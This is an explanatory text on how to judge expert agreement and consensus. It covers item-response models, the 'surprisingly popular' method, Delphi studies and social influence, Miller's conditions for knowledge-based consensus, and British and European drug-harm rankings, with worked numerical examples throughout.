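In the Delft data, agreement among experts was almost useless as a general sign of accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 test questions. One of the measures of agreement was whether experts' 90% ranges caught or missed the same true values. Within a panel, the correlation between how much experts agreed with their colleagues and how accurate they were averaged −0.08.

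Panels varied widely around this average. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were the most accurate in some panels and the least accurate in others. Which of these happened depended mainly on whether the panel as a whole was accurate. An organiser would therefore need to know that the panel was accurate before using agreement to find its best members.

### Correcting for how experts use a scale

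Item-response models apply a similar idea to scores. They come from educational testing, where they estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In a risk panel, they estimate each risk's severity along with each expert's strictness and reliability.

In one common version, risk *i* has a severity θᵢ. Expert *j* perceives this severity with a random error, whose standard deviation is σⱼ, and turns the perception into a score using personal thresholds. If τⱼₖ is the threshold between scores *k* and *k* + 1, then

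P(score ≤ *k*) = Φ((τⱼₖ − θᵢ)/σⱼ)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose a hazard has a severity of 0.5 and two experts both have a σ of 1. One gives at least 4 out of 5 to anything that seems worse than 0, and the other only to things that seem worse than 1. The first will score the hazard 4 or 5 about 69% of the time and the second only 31%, although they perceive it equally well. A simple average would treat this as disagreement about the hazard, while the model attributes it to the thresholds. The model also gives more influence to experts with a small σ.

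The experts must score enough of the same risks. If one expert scores only floods and another only cyberattacks, the first expert's low scores could mean that floods are mild or that the expert tends to give low scores. The Varieties of Democracy project, in which experts score countries' political institutions, uses a model of this kind. The project links the experts' scales by having some of them score several countries and asking them to score the same invented cases.

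Such a model could have helped with the three psychiatrists who rated AI-written replies, because it can estimate separate thresholds for empathy, boundaries and harm. But it can't recover information that the scores don't contain. Psychiatrist 3 gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so those scores contain almost no information about which replies were better.

In these models, "severity" means whatever the experts' scores have in common, including any shared error. An expert who alone avoids that error will appear to have a large σ, so their scores will get less weight. A model fitted to a single round of the town's judgements could therefore treat C's consistent disagreement as random error.

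### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

The methods based on agreement usually favor the majority's answer, but the "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, can select a minority's answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

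Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts few "no" answers, and "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning that more people give it than predicted.

The same reasoning applies to an invented panel of 20 experts who must say whether flood or power failure is the greater danger to a town. Suppose 90% of experts would say flood if flood were worse, and 65% would still say flood if power failure were worse, because few know how much depends on one substation. The experts know these percentages, and before looking at the evidence they all think there is a 70% chance that flood is worse.

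Power failure is in fact worse, but 13 of the 20 experts say flood. By Bayes' rule, an expert whose evidence points to flood puts the chance that flood is worse at 76%. That expert predicts that 0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 65%, or about 84%, will say flood. An expert whose evidence points to power failure puts the chance that flood is worse at 40% and predicts that 75% will say flood. The average prediction is 81%, but only 65% say flood. The method chooses power failure because it gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 19%.

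This works because every prediction is a mixture of the two possible results, 90% and 65%, so it lies between them. The real vote must be one of the two. If power failure is worse, flood will get fewer votes than predicted, and if flood is worse, it will get more, regardless of the size of the majority.

The method can therefore overturn a wrong majority when a minority has better evidence and realises that most people lack it. Prelec and colleagues found that it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting in tests on subjects such as US state capitals, general knowledge and artwork prices. But those questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to rare hazards.

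The method can't help if nobody has the better evidence. It can also go wrong if people misjudge what others think. Suppose a few experts hold a mistaken theory about cyberattacks that the others have barely heard of. If the others predict that nobody will choose cyberattack, a few votes will make that answer surprisingly popular. Conversely, if an informed minority assumes that everybody shares its knowledge, its predictions will make the correct answer look less popular than expected.

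The method's answer to the question about strokes and accidents would have depended on what the students predicted others would choose. If they had predicted that 10% would choose stroke, half the actual share, the method would have correctly given stroke. If most had found the question hard and predicted an even split, it would have given accidents, the majority's wrong answer.

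## What do discussion and repeated polling do to disagreement?

The town's planner could show A, B and C one another's rankings and ask them to think again. Their lists would probably become more alike, but this could be either because the experts had learned something or because C was tired of being the only one who disagreed.

The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting and see a summary of the group's answers in between. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early application in 1963. Each cycle of asking and analysing is a round, and a typical study runs as follows:

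1. The organiser chooses the experts, the questions and the rule for stopping.
2. Each expert answers alone and may give reasons.
3. The organiser summarises the answers, for example as a median and a histogram, and collects the reasons without names.
4. Each expert looks at the summary and the reasons, then keeps or changes their own answer.
5. The organiser repeats steps 3 and 4 until the stopping rule applies.

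When responses are anonymous, a famous professor's opinion carries no more weight than a junior engineer's unless the professor's reasons are better. Some pressure to conform remains, though, because an expert who gave a score of 5 can see from the histogram that the other 18 experts all gave a 2.

### Why answers converge

Suppose C drops the concern about cyberattacks in the second round and copies A's original list. Kendall's *W* for the three rankings rises from 0.24 in the first round to 0.91.

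C may have misunderstood the question. If C had ranked the hazards by the worst that could happen, and A and B by what would probably happen, a clearer definition would end the disagreement without anyone changing their view of the town's risks. Or C may have learned a relevant fact, for example from an anonymous comment that the substation now has a backup. Or C may have learned nothing and given way because holding out alone is uncomfortable.

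C could also have stopped replying. *W* for A and B alone is 0.90, so the planner would see almost the same rise whether C had changed sides or dropped out.

A large panel can also reach consensus because dissenters drop out. If 34 of 50 experts call a risk severe, agreement is 68%. If two of those 34 and eight of the other 16 then leave, agreement among the remaining 40 is 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the experts who stayed. Asking experts to explain every changed answer helps to distinguish those who were persuaded from those who gave in, though people who gave in may invent respectable reasons.

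### When to stop

*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* describes two ways to decide how long a study lasts. The organiser can fix the number of rounds in advance or continue until the answers meet some criterion. Either way, the organiser should choose the rule before collecting data, to avoid the temptation to stop at whichever round looks best.

Researchers who use the Delphi method do not always define consensus in advance. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* compares earlier reviews of the method. In one review, 89% of the studies had defined consensus in advance, but in three others 43% to 47% had. One review found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus. In another, the share of experts who had to agree ranged from 20% to 100%, although most studies required at least 60%.

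These choices can change the result. If 72% of a panel gives a risk one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, the panel has reached consensus under the 70% rule in *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage*, but not under the 80% rule in *Development of Principles for Health-Related Information on Social Media*. Under the 85% threshold in *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study from 2026, the researchers would have asked about the item again in the next round.

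Another kind of rule is based on stability, which means that the answers have stopped changing. A panel can have either stability or consensus without the other. If 20 people split evenly between "high" and "low" and all repeat their answers in the next round, the panel is stable but has no consensus. Suppose instead that 15 of 20 answer "high" in each round, but five people switch from "high" to "low" between rounds and five switch the other way. An organiser who compared only the percentages would see 75% agreement both times and miss that only half the panel gave the same answer twice. Kappa between the two rounds is −0.33, which is worse than chance.

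*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) tracked consensus and stability in a three-round study with 12 participants and eight statements. It assessed consensus by checking whether agreement rose, ratings of importance drew closer together and participants wrote fewer comments. It assessed stability by calculating kappa between one round's rankings and the next. In the social media principles study, the researchers wanted to measure stability with weighted kappa, which other researchers most often recommend, but they had revised the principles between rounds, so the two sets of answers no longer concerned the same items. Improving a question in response to comments can therefore make it impossible to measure stability.

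The emergency care study required at least 70% of experts to be on the same side and at least 70% to have stayed on the side they chose in the previous round. Every item that reached consensus was also stable, so the stability condition did not change which items qualified. Stability matters more when experts disagree, because it gives the organiser a reason to stop other than agreement. If ten experts have twice explained why they think a risk is low and ten others have twice explained why they think it is high, another round will probably frustrate them without changing many answers. The British study, for example, reported items without a consensus after the third round as areas of divergence instead of discarding them.

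### When people see one another's guesses

None of these rules shows whether the later answers are better. Researchers need questions with known answers to test that, and experiments using such questions have produced opposite results.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth, but nothing for agreement itself. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates.

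Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the differences between the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. In a group of 12, the truth is most central when six estimates lie on each side of it. When students saw others' estimates, the truth lay about one estimate further from the centre, so an outsider who used the range of answers to measure uncertainty would have been more likely to be misled. The students also became more confident.

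Showing students the average rather than the median may also have influenced the result. Switzerland had 198 murders in 2006, and the median first guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses raised the average to 838. For all six questions, the median guess was too low and the average too high. Students who saw the average therefore tended to revise upwards, towards the truth, and Lorenz and colleagues think this explains a slight fall in the groups' error. A Delphi organiser who reported the median would not have produced this effect.

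Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other people's answers could make a group more accurate. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of two kinds of 40-person network. In the decentralised networks everybody saw the answers of the same number of others, while in the centralised ones everybody saw the answer of a single central person. People in the control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

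According to Penn Engineering, the control groups did not improve and may have become slightly worse, while the groups with equal connections became far more accurate than their first averages. Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), explains that whether the centralised groups improved depended on how accurate the central person was.

The average improved because the more accurate people changed their answers less. If everyone had moved towards the others to the same degree, equal connections would have left the average where it was. The statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model shows how this works. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose a flood would damage 250 homes. One expert estimates 240 and gives their own estimate a weight of 80%. Another estimates 180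 and gives theirs a weight of 40%. After one round, the first says 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 180 = 228 and the second says 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 240 = 216. Their average has risen from 210 to 222, and if they continue they will converge on 225. If the weights were reversed, so that the less accurate expert changed less, they would converge on 195.

So Delphi feedback works best when the experts who know more also change their answers less. This pattern seems likely when people can tell whether they know the answer. It is less likely for rare hazards, where an expert may be confident only because the evidence misleads everyone in the same way.

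### The group's error and its members' errors

Some of the conflict between studies comes from measuring different things. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, separate the error of the group's average from the average error of its members:

change in members' average squared error = change in the group's squared error + change in the variance of the answers

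This follows from the rule that average squared error is bias squared plus noise squared. If the answers draw together, noise falls, so the members' average squared error must fall by more than the group's squared error does, or rise by less.

In the earlier example with 250 marbles, three people guessed 220, 230 and 240. Their average squared error was 467, and the squared error of their average was 400. If they talk and all settle on 229, both errors become 441, so the group's estimate is less accurate than before, although its members are more accurate on average. The person who guessed 240 loses the most accuracy, as their squared error rises from 100 to 441.

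Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published papers. In each trial, one group answered one question and then had a chance to revise their answers. The answers moved closer together in 90% of trials and further apart in 9%. Individuals usually became more accurate, even in conditions where the group's average became less accurate. Similarly, the students in Zurich could become more accurate individually while their collective error hardly changed.

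Even the best expert can gain by listening to the group, but giving its view too much weight makes the expert's estimate worse. For example, if an expert's errors have a variance of 1, the average of the rest of the group has an error variance of 4, and the errors are unrelated and unbiased, the best weight for the expert to give the group's average is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This reduces the expert's error variance to 0.8, while a weight of 50% would raise it to 1.25.

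These gains matter to a council that consults one expert at a time. A planner who would average the panel's first answers anyway already benefits from errors cancelling out, so the planner gains only if the average itself moves closer to the truth.

### Exchanging numbers or talking

In a conversation, one talkative or persuasive person can have far more influence than in a Delphi study. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that the chance of discussion moving the group's average toward the truth therefore depends on the first estimates. They define φ as the share of people whose first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth. If everyone is equally likely to be the most influential person, φ is roughly the chance that this person pulls the average in the right direction.

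Five experts might estimate the number of homes a flood would damage at 100, 120, 150, 180 and 950, for an average of 300. Discussion might then move the group a third of the way from this average toward the estimate of whoever dominates. If the truth is 200, four of the five experts would improve the average by dominating, so φ is 0.8. If the truth is 450, only the expert who said 950 would improve it, so φ is 0.2.

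The heuristic can fail when a leader on the right side is very inaccurate, because that leader can pull the group past the truth. The three researchers tested their argument on earlier data, including the Zurich and 2017 experiments, and then on a new experiment with a wide range of φ. They concluded that discussion sometimes helps more than exchanging numbers and sometimes does harm, while exchanging numbers has a steadier effect.

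An organiser cannot calculate φ for a real hazard without knowing the true value. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a partial substitute, the shape of the first estimates. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. When the estimates were roughly symmetrical, groups with evenly spread influence had smaller errors. When most estimates were low and a few were huge, as in most of the tasks, groups did better if influence was concentrated. A few huge estimates can pull a plain average far too high, but so few people make them that the most influential members are unlikely to be among them.

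That result applies to estimates of positive quantities with no upper limit. In a ranking of five hazards, nobody can place a hazard lower than fifth, so one eccentric expert distorts the average less, and the planner has less reason to let one person lead. The result also concerns a leader who could be anyone, whereas real committees choose their chairs, sometimes for their knowledge and sometimes for their seniority.

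### Would a second panel agree?

Agreement within a panel doesn't show that another panel would reach the same conclusion. Before any discussion, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a panel's average gives a fair prediction of how closely that average would match another panel's. In the earlier example, the ICC for the average of five experts was 0.77, so the averages of two separate panels of five from the same pool should correlate at about 0.77. This calculation no longer works once the members have influenced one another, because their answers are no longer independent.

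Discussion can even make panels less alike. In the model that Almaatouq and colleagues use, a group's final answer gives a share ω to one influential person and the rest to the plain average of all *n* members. If first estimates vary independently with variance σ², the variance of the final answer from one panel to another is

σ²(ω² + (1 − ω²)/*n*)

With 12 experts and a σ of 30 homes, the averages of panels without a leader have a standard deviation of 30/√12, or 8.7 homes. If each panel has a randomly chosen leader with an ω of one third, the standard deviation rises to 12.9 homes. The members of each panel may now all give the same number, even though that number depends more than before on who was on the panel.

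Real cases are hard to interpret. The two teams whose lists of antibiotic failures differed so much came from different hospitals, so their leaders may not have caused the difference. On AI, Saeri and colleagues compare their expert panel with forecasting tournaments. Tournament forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, while the panel put it above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the panel counted a million deaths as a catastrophe and one of the tournaments required 800 million.

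A better test is to split one pool of experts at random into two panels, give both the same questions and feedback procedure, and keep them apart until the end. The correlation between their final rankings would show how much the result depended on the panel, and the organiser could still combine the rankings afterwards. The Zurich experiment had a similar design, with four groups answering each question under each condition, but Lorenz and colleagues used it to compare conditions, not to measure how closely the groups' answers matched.

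### Risks to two New Zealand bays

Discussion can reveal that people are using different words for the same danger, which an exchange of numbers cannot. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017) studied experts on the fisheries, shellfish farming, recreation or biodiversity of Tasman Bay and Golden Bay, at the northern end of New Zealand's South Island. In individual interviews, each expert ranked up to five risks to their own subject and estimated the impact of each from 0 (none) to 1 (total loss), with a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate.

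The experts then attended a workshop modelled on the Delphi method. They saw the combined results of the interviews, defended their views in facilitated discussions, and filled in new forms individually. Fourteen experts answered both before and after.

Afterwards, the experts on every subject ranked risks more consistently. Singh and colleagues measured this with a homogeneity score that runs from 0.5 to 1. The score rose most for recreation, from 0.91 to 0.96, and least for shellfish farming, from 0.93 to 0.95. The experts' best estimates also moved closer to the group's mean, by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

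Much of the convergence came from experts realising that they had used different names for the same concern. In the interviews, some had named farming, others forestry and others land clearing. In the workshop, many of them found that they were all worried about sediment washing into the bays, and sedimentation rose from tenth to first in the ranking for fisheries. In these cases, the researchers compared an expert's earlier score for farming with that expert's later score for sedimentation, so the consistency figures depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which risks were the same.

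New information also played a part. The recreation experts had ranked sedimentation 11th but moved it to 4th after hearing from the fisheries and biodiversity experts. Bathers and anglers depend on the life in the bays, so the change looks like learning, although it might also be deference to colleagues who knew more biology.

As the experts' best estimates converged, the ranges around them widened. The gap between an expert's minimum and maximum grew by an average of 0.09 for shellfish farming and 0.16 for biodiversity. Singh and colleagues argue that their result counts against groupthink, in which members suppress doubts and become surer of themselves. The students in Zurich, by contrast, had become more confident as they converged. This may be because the students saw only that others gave similar numbers, which gave them a reason to feel reassured, whereas experts who have to defend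 an estimate may hear of complications.

The study had no control group, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the experts might have widened their ranges simply because they had more time to think. Each subject also had only two to six experts. Wider ranges are an improvement if the earlier ones were too narrow, as experts' ranges often are, but the study could not check this because nobody knows the true impacts.

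### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The survey of AI experts by Saeri and colleagues was a much larger Delphi study, with three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and comment summaries, some written by AI. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Comparing their early answers with those of the other 58 would show whether dissenters were more likely to leave.

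The comments show that the procedure brought out ambiguities. One expert, commenting on AI systems that work less well for some groups, asked whether "harm" meant all the harm from a system or only the extra harm compared with not using AI. The expert's example was a kidney-function formula that puts some patients at a disadvantage in getting transplants, when the alternative might be a test they could not afford. Two experts who agreed on every fact about the formula could still give it very different scores if they interpreted "harm" differently.

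Saeri and colleagues set a rule for consensus on some questions. Experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations, such as AI developers and users, were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A pairing of group and risk reached consensus if at least 90% of its ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Of the pairings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and disagree about who is moderately vulnerable.

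Part of this gap comes from the rule itself. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half of the experts chose 5, which is already close to the required 60%. But the median can be 3 even if only 20% of experts choose 3, as when 40% choose 1 or 2 and 40% choose 4 or 5.

The end of the scale also hides disagreement. Suppose experts' underlying views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert gives the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. If the curve is centred on 3, only 38% choose 3 and 87% choose 2, 3 or 4, so the rating fails both conditions. If the same curve is centred on 5, everybody who would have gone higher also has to choose 5, so 69% choose 5 and 93% choose 4 or 5, and the rating passes.

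The rule also differs across the study's documents. The methods description requires more than 60% of answers to be on the median, a supplement requires more than 50%, and some chart captions give only the 90% condition. Under the 50% version, a median of 5 automatically meets the second condition. The table shows the largest standard deviation at which an invented panel of this kind would pass each version.

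| Rule | Views centred on 5 | Views centred on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median | 1.17 points | 0.91 points |
| The same, and more than 50% on the median | 1.17 points | 0.74 points |
| The same, and more than 60% on the median | 1.17 points | 0.59 points |

Under the strictest version, experts can be twice as far apart on an extreme rating as on a moderate one and still count as having reached consensus. Part of the gap between 81% and 14% may still be real, because experts may well find it easier to agree that the public is exposed to false information than to agree on how exposed a software company is. The data are public, so an analyst could estimate the real difference with an item-response model.

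### How firm is the order of the AI risks?

Saeri and colleagues did not apply the consensus rule to the severity ranking because they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for probabilities spread over several levels of harm. The list of the most severe risks is therefore based on averages, and the researchers note that experts differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe.

The top five averages are 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44, a range of 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the individual experts' averages had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the standard error for a risk with 80 raters would be 0.09, larger than the gap between first and fifth place. The chances of a catastrophe differ more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, but their 95% intervals overlap (16.9–26.4% and 8.9–18.1%). A government could reasonably treat all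 five as serious risks, but it should not use their order to decide which to fund first.

Experts also rated only the risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Level noise, the tendency of some experts to give higher scores in general, can therefore change the order. If the specialists in one risk scored every risk a twentieth of a point higher than other experts did, that alone could move their risk from fifth to first. People may also specialise in a risk because it worries them. Each expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks on average, so an analyst could reduce the problem by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

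The third limit is that the survey filled in the experts' earlier answers in the second and third rounds to save them time. An expert who thought hard and confirmed a score left the same record as one who clicked past it. The study therefore cannot show how consistent the experts were with themselves, and a measure of stability would have overstated their consistency. Saeri and colleagues considered a stability criterion but decided against it because they found it harder for readers to interpret.

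Blank forms would have helped, but not enough to measure self-consistency, because the experts had seen their colleagues' answers by then and might have changed their minds for good reasons. The organisers could have tested self-consistency cleanly by asking a random group of experts to rate a few risks again before seeing any feedback. With more than 200 participants, even a tenth of the panel would have given a rough idea of how much of the disagreement came from answers the same experts would not have repeated.

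## When is a consensus evidence of shared knowledge?

A council that receives a panel's agreed ranking usually knows too little about the hazards to check it. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) asked when people in this position may infer from experts' agreement that a claim is true.

### Looking for the best explanation

According to Miller, an outsider may infer that experts know something if their knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. Similarly, someone who hears squeaks in the kitchen, finds the cheese chewed and sees a hole under the cupboard can infer that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains the evidence. Miller considers this principle uncontroversial, but it is hard to rule out other explanations of the agreement, and he discusses three of them.

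Experts may agree on the truth through luck rather than shared knowledge, when they could easily have agreed on something false, like a person who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. Something may also systematically mislead them, such as a shared prejudice or evidence that points to the wrong conclusion, which Miller calls epistemic misfortune. Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses when they wrote a consensus report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and they believed that the public coped badly with uncertainty.

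Miller uses "consensus" to mean that a group lets a claim stand as its position, whatever each member privately believes. The agreement must be very wide but need not be complete. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but research, treatment and teaching are all based on the claim that it does.

A claim can be true even if the consensus about it fails Miller's test. But the agreement is then not additional evidence for it, so an outsider has to rely on the existing evidence.

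### Miller's three conditions

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. Each is a matter of degree.

Social calibration means that the experts use their terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller includes it to rule out agreement on words alone. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document, but one scholar argues that it succeeded largely by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Another philosopher, Steve Fuller, thinks experts must also share an understanding of the theory they accept. Miller disagrees. Physicists have conflicting views of what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, so they can have a genuine consensus about what the theory predicts.

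Apparent consilience of evidence means that several kinds of evidence, from different techniques, seem to support the claim, and that the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. This condition guards against agreement produced by a single method. If a pattern appears under several types of microscope, it is probably in the sample and not an artefact of one instrument. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because there is no single accepted way to combine different kinds of evidence. For example, medical researchers who all rank randomised trials above observational studies can still draw different conclusions from the same set of studies.

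Social diversity means that the people who agree differ in background, employer and interests. Miller uses an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer to show why varied evidence is not enough. The evidence includes both population studies and chemical analyses of smoke, but tobacco companies paid for all of it, so their money explains the agreement better than knowledge does. An outsider would want to see publicly funded researchers and non-smokers among those who agree.

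Diversity also protects against influences that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a drug trial. A more varied group is also more likely to come up with rival theories. Experts are partly lucky if they accept a correct theory only because nobody thought of a tempting false one.

### Tucker's version and the problem of coinciding biases

Aviezer Tucker, also a philosopher, had made a similar argument in 2003. Miller's review *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* lists Tucker's conditions: nobody coerced the experts, there are enough of them, and they are "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no group among them shares an interest, ideology or other property that could explain their agreement. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If treated patients have nothing in common but the treatment, the treatment probably caused their recovery. Soviet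 biologists' support for Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation doesn't meet the conditions because dissenters risked being sent to the Gulag. The agreement between the town's experts A and B wouldn't meet them either if both had trained under the same teacher.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon objects that unrelated biases can push different people towards the same conclusion. Tucker considers this unlikely in a large, varied group. If *C* is the consensus, *K* is shared knowledge and each *B* is the bias of one subgroup, he compares

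*P*(*C*|*B*₁) × *P*(*C*|*B*₂) × … × *P*(*C*|*B*ₙ)

with *P*(*C*|*K*), the chance of a consensus if the experts know the truth. Suppose each subgroup's bias gives it a 70% chance of accepting the claim. Four subgroups would all accept it 24% of the time, but ten would do so less than 3% of the time. If knowledge produces a consensus half the time, it predicts the agreement of ten subgroups about 18 times as well as bias does.

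The multiplication is valid only if the biases are unrelated, which is doubtful for the same reasons that experts' errors correlate. The comparison also leaves out how plausible each explanation was to begin with. If an outsider first thought bias nine times as likely as knowledge, a factor of 18 would make knowledge only twice as likely as bias.

Miller's counterexample is the consensus, from the mid-1950s to about the mid-1980s, that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. Several separate influences favoured it. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would lead to one course of antibiotics replacing years of antacids. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured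 himself to try to overturn the consensus. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

Tucker can reply that such cases were never consensuses, because he counts an agreement as a consensus only if no expert dissents. Miller thinks this standard rules out nearly every real agreement. If 100 experts each independently have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all 100 will accept it only 0.6% of the time, but at least 90 will accept it 99% of the time.

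In a later book, Tucker says that outsiders can discount dissenters who are so alike that their bias is obvious, according to a summary in Vridar's *how to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025). This may work for a lobby group, but likeness can't reveal bias when there is only one dissenter. On a panel as small as the town's, the planner would need evidence of bias before discounting C.

### Can an outsider check the conditions?

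Diversity is the easiest condition to check, because a council can ask for the experts' employers, training and sources of funding. The council can also check calibration, at least roughly, by reading the definitions the panel used. Consilience is much harder to check, because an outsider can count the kinds of evidence a report cites but may not know what it leaves out. Someone looking into ulcers in 1970 could have found a published refutation of the bacterial theory and a physiological reason to reject it, and would have needed expert help to see that the theory deserved more attention.

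Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, accepts that outsiders cannot replace experts' judgement of the evidence with their own, but he rejects automatic trust. In early 2020, the British government's scientific advisers agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical. Two parliamentary committees later criticised ministers for not challenging this view and found "a degree of groupthink" that had made officials less open to approaches used elsewhere. Miller notes that the committees had the benefit of hindsight. Still, a minister who knew no epidemiology could have asked why other countries were acting differently.

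The historian of science Naomi Oreskes suggests asking how a field reached its consensus, for example whether dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case. Miller used to argue against relying on such questions, since a good process can produce a bad result. By 2024, he saw them as complementing his own conditions, partly because both involve examining many of the same facts. For a Delphi study, a council could ask to see the dissenting comments and what the organisers did with them.

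Unanimity in a large field can be a warning sign. Even compelling evidence usually fails to persuade everyone, so complete agreement may mean that someone has silenced the dissenters. This reasoning doesn't apply to small panels. If each of ten independent experts has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, all ten will accept it about 60% of the time.

### Can a whole field meet the conditions and be wrong?

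Miller says his conditions make knowledge likely but do not guarantee it. A diverse field with shared standards and varied evidence can still be wrong if nobody has thought of the right theory. He imagines two communities that follow the same rules of criticism and are considering the same theory. One adopts a better theory after somebody thinks of it, while the other keeps the old theory because nobody does. Members of the second community cannot discover their mistake by checking that they followed the rules.

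Experts can also be right about one setting and wrong about another. In 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in northern England. Radiologists confidently predicted that caesium levels would soon fall, using a model based on observations of alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium in place. But plants kept taking it up from Cumbria's acid peat, and the predictions repeatedly failed. A national consensus about floods or power failures may likewise be wrong for a particular town.

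Miller's conditions can also conflict. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that too much diversity gives people too much freedom in interpreting evidence, and that rigorous methods of assessment constrain them better. Miller answers that experts need to share only basic terms and standards, and can differ in everything else. Haixin Dang, whom he quotes, adds that a group can be justified in its conclusion even if its members have different reasons for it.

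This works as long as the shared standards are sound. Another philosopher, Menachem Fisch, argues that insiders can't fully criticise the standards their own criticism rests on, and need a challenge from someone who doesn't accept them. A panel that excludes everyone who rejects its scoring form will look better calibrated, but it will be less likely to find out that the form is faulty.

### Joint statements and counted opinions

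Pham (2020), in *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, argues that outsiders should judge a jointly written statement differently from a count of how many individuals hold each view. In a collaboration, people with different skills divide the work and agree on a position for the group, and often no member could check all of the work.

Pham's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports are joint work of this kind. Sceptics cite individual scientists who disagree, and Oreskes replied by classifying published papers and finding none that opposed the consensus. Pham thinks both sides wrongly treat the IPCC's position as a vote. She proposes asking instead whether the group gives fair credit, lets members participate respectfully, holds its leaders accountable and allows complaints to someone outside. She concludes that the IPCC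 generally meets these criteria and therefore deserves trust.

Her distinction matters for risk panels because a score that 40 people agreed on together is one group judgement, not 40 separate ones. Her criteria also make members more likely to speak up when they spot a mistake. But the criteria mostly concern how members treat one another. The geneticists of 1956 could have met all four and still hidden their disagreements from the public, so an outsider would also need to ask about the evidence.

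### Two rankings of drug harms

Two studies of drugs show how Miller's conditions apply to a risk ranking. In *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), members of Britain's Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs met for a day and scored 20 drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harms to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harms to others, such as crime and damage to families. The panel then weighted the criteria by importance, and each drug's overall score was the weighted average of its 16 scores.

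*European rating of drug harms* (van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise with 40 experts from 21 European Union countries. On each criterion, the experts gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the others in proportion. Each expert first considered a score alone, then the group discussed the scores and agreed on one.

| | British panel | European panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, overall score | 72 | 72 |
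| Heroin, overall score | 55 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine, overall score | 54 | 50 |
| Tobacco, rank | 6th | 4th |
| Methadone, rank | 10th | 12th |
| Weight of all harms to users | 46% | 53% |
| Weight of crime | 10.2% | 2.9% |

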